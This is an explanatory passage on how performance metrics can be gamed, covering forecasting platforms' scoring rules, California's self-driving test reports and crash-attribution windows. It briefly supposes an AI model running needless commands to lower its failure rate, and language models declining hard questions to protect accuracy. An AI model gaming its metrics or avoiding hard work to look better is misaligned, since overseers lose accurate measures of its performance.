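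On 12 October, Arena also replaced its score for recovering from failed commands, which had ignored sessions without a failure, with the number of failures per command. The new score gives credit for faultless sessions, but the model still controls how many commands it runs. A model with two failures in ten commands could lower its failure rate from 20% to 10% by running ten unnecessary commands that succeed.

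Many models' scores shifted after the October change. Arena changed how it detects failures at the same time, so the shift does not isolate the effect of the denominator. It also does not show that any model made mistakes or added commands to improve its score.

### Why an average Brier score rewards easy questions

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, people estimate the probability of future events. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

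q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero when p = q, so forecasters do best on any single question by reporting the probability they believe. The second term depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin toss but 0.0475 for an event with a 95% chance, so people who choose their own questions can improve their average by choosing predictable ones.

Suppose half the questions are about events with a 95% chance and half about events with a 60% chance. A forecaster who knows every probability exactly and answers every question has an expected average Brier score of 0.144. Another forecaster always gives a probability ten percentage points too low but answers only the 95% questions, for an expected average of 0.0575. If the second forecaster answered every question, the expected average would be 0.154.

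Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, calculated which questions a forecaster should skip to protect their average score. Someone with an average squared error of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, should skip any event with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly. A forecast between 40% and 60% will worsen that average whatever the outcome, because its squared error will exceed 0.16. Language models that decline hard questions to protect their accuracy have the same incentive.

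Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tend to select more questions than bad forecasters do, and that data on question choice can improve estimates of skill. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that good records come mainly from answering a few easy questions. The reason for the association is unclear, since skilled people may enjoy forecasting more, or practice may have made them skilled. If a platform began to treat activity as a sign of skill, forecasters could answer more questions just to appear skilled.

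Averaging can distort forecasts even on a single question. Sempere and Lawsen prove that under Good Judgment Open's rule, a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by reporting a much higher probability than they believe. This incentive can arise when a tournament averages daily errors on a question that closes as soon as the event happens. If such a question stays open for at most two days, with a 20% chance of the event on each day, the honest forecast on the first day is 36%. But the first day's forecast determines the whole score if the event happens that day and only half the score otherwise, so a forecast of about 47% has the best expected score.

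### Rules against picking easy questions

The most direct fix is to make every question compulsory and give missing forecasts a stated score. If a missing forecast counts as 50%, it scores 0.25, and nobody who knows the true probability can expect to do worse by answering. But compulsory questions take more of each participant's time, and people can answer carelessly on subjects they know nothing about. Participants can also still choose which tournaments to enter.

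A platform can instead fill in the crowd's forecast when someone skips a question. Forecasters then have a reason to answer only if they expect to be closer to the truth than the crowd. But someone who answers nothing gets the crowd's score, which is at least as good as the average score of the individual forecasts behind it, because averaging cancels some of their errors.

Relative scores subtract the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the crowd's forecast is c and the forecaster knows the true probability q, the expected difference is −(c − q)², so the question's difficulty cancels out. An average of relative scores still rewards choosing questions selectively, because forecasters can gain most where the crowd is most wrong. If the crowd gives 5% to an event that a forecaster knows won't happen, a forecast of 0% earns −0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters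 tend to average −0.05 or better, so this perfect forecast would worsen their average.

Adding up relative scores removes that reason to skip. CSET-Foretell, another forecasting platform, used such a total, but a total can reward people for copying the crowd. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a newcomer copies their average, 40%. If the event happens, the newcomer's squared error is 0.36 and the other two average 0.40. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.16 and 0.20. The newcomer gains 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts, and can repeat this on every question. A platform can prevent this by comparing people with the score of the crowd's average forecast instead of the average of individual scores, so that copying that forecast scores zero.

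| Rule | Effect of skipping a question | What a forecaster can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | None on the average | Answering only predictable questions |
| Compulsory questions | Stated score for a missing forecast | Choosing which tournaments to enter |
| Crowd's forecast fills gaps | Same score as the crowd | Matching the crowd without any work |
| Average relative score | None on the average | Answering only where the crowd is badly wrong |
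| Total relative score | Zero | Copying the crowd on many questions, if the comparison is with individual scores |

Metaculus used a different rule: people generally lost points only if they were wrong and confident. One of the two researchers, a top-50 forecaster there, thought a newcomer who copied the crowd could reach the top 100 within a few months. The two researchers also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse than the crowd per question. This suggests that answering many questions helped that person's rank, but it doesn't show that the person copied the crowd, and one case is little evidence of how common this was.

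Relative scores also let a forecaster make a main account look better by making bad forecasts from extra accounts, and they give forecasters less reason to share what they know with rivals. Under any of these rules, if only the top few places win prizes, a forecaster may need to exaggerate probabilities to have a chance of winning.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and disengagements each year. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. Miles per disengagement is a simple measure of progress, but the companies influenced both numbers.

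Suppose a self-driving car has one disengagement every 10,000 miles on quiet roads and one every 500 miles downtown. If it drives 50,000 miles on each, it will have 105 disengagements, or one every 952 miles. If 95,000 of the 100,000 miles are on quiet roads, it will have about 19.5, or one every 5,128 miles. The car appears more than five times better, although its software hasn't changed.

Companies also decided how readily their safety drivers should take over. A driver who takes over whenever a situation looks doubtful makes the test safer but raises the disengagement rate. A low rate could therefore reflect good software, easy roads or drivers who waited longer to take over. The reports described the circumstances of each disengagement, but nobody could observe what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in.

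Autonomous test vehicles in California covered more than 9 million miles between 1 December 2024 and 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). These were the last annual figures before the rules changed. The department, which regulates these vehicles, warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. They left out simulations, private roads, tests in other states and driving under a deployment permit, which is the stage after testing. A company's most mature operations could therefore be missing from its record.

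California adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later than others. Companies must report system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Police can also issue notices to companies whose vehicles break traffic laws. The reported events depend less on a safety driver's judgement than disengagements did, and police notices come from outside the company.

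Companies can still affect the new numbers. Under the department's February proposal, a braking event counted only if the car slowed by at least 3 metres per second, braked harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and was on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A company could therefore record fewer events if its software braked in two short bursts or if it tested mainly on slower streets. There is no evidence that companies do either. Mileage figures make it possible to calculate rates, but they don't correct for a company's choice of roads.

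The regulations also require 50,000 test miles for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, in each phase of testing before a company can move on. A minimum prevents a company from stopping after a short lucky run, but 50,000 miles is a small sample for rare events. If a vehicle drives that far without a serious failure, its true rate of serious failures could still be as high as one every 16,700 miles, the upper 95% confidence limit if failures are independent. Companies must therefore also submit a structured argument that their vehicles are safe.

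### Crashes after the system has switched off

A crash record also needs a rule for when a system's responsibility ends. If a crash counted only when the system was in control at impact, the system could avoid a bad record by switching off just before. It would then control when its record stops, whether or not anyone intended it.

In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, the Autopilot driver-assistance system had disengaged less than one second before the first impact. A rule that counted only crashes in which Autopilot was active at the moment of impact could have left such crashes out. The timing does not show that Tesla designed the system to avoid blame, since software may disengage when it can no longer handle a situation, and drivers may brake at the last moment.

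NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes. A crash can count if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began, so handing control to the driver at the last second doesn't remove it from the record. California's February proposal aligned the state's crash reporting with the June 2025 version of this order.

The window makes the opposite error more likely, that of counting crashes the system did not cause. If a driver takes over safely and causes a crash 20 seconds later, the crash still counts. The window also doesn't adjust for mileage or choice of roads, so a company that drives more, or in heavier traffic, can report more crashes than one with a less safe system.
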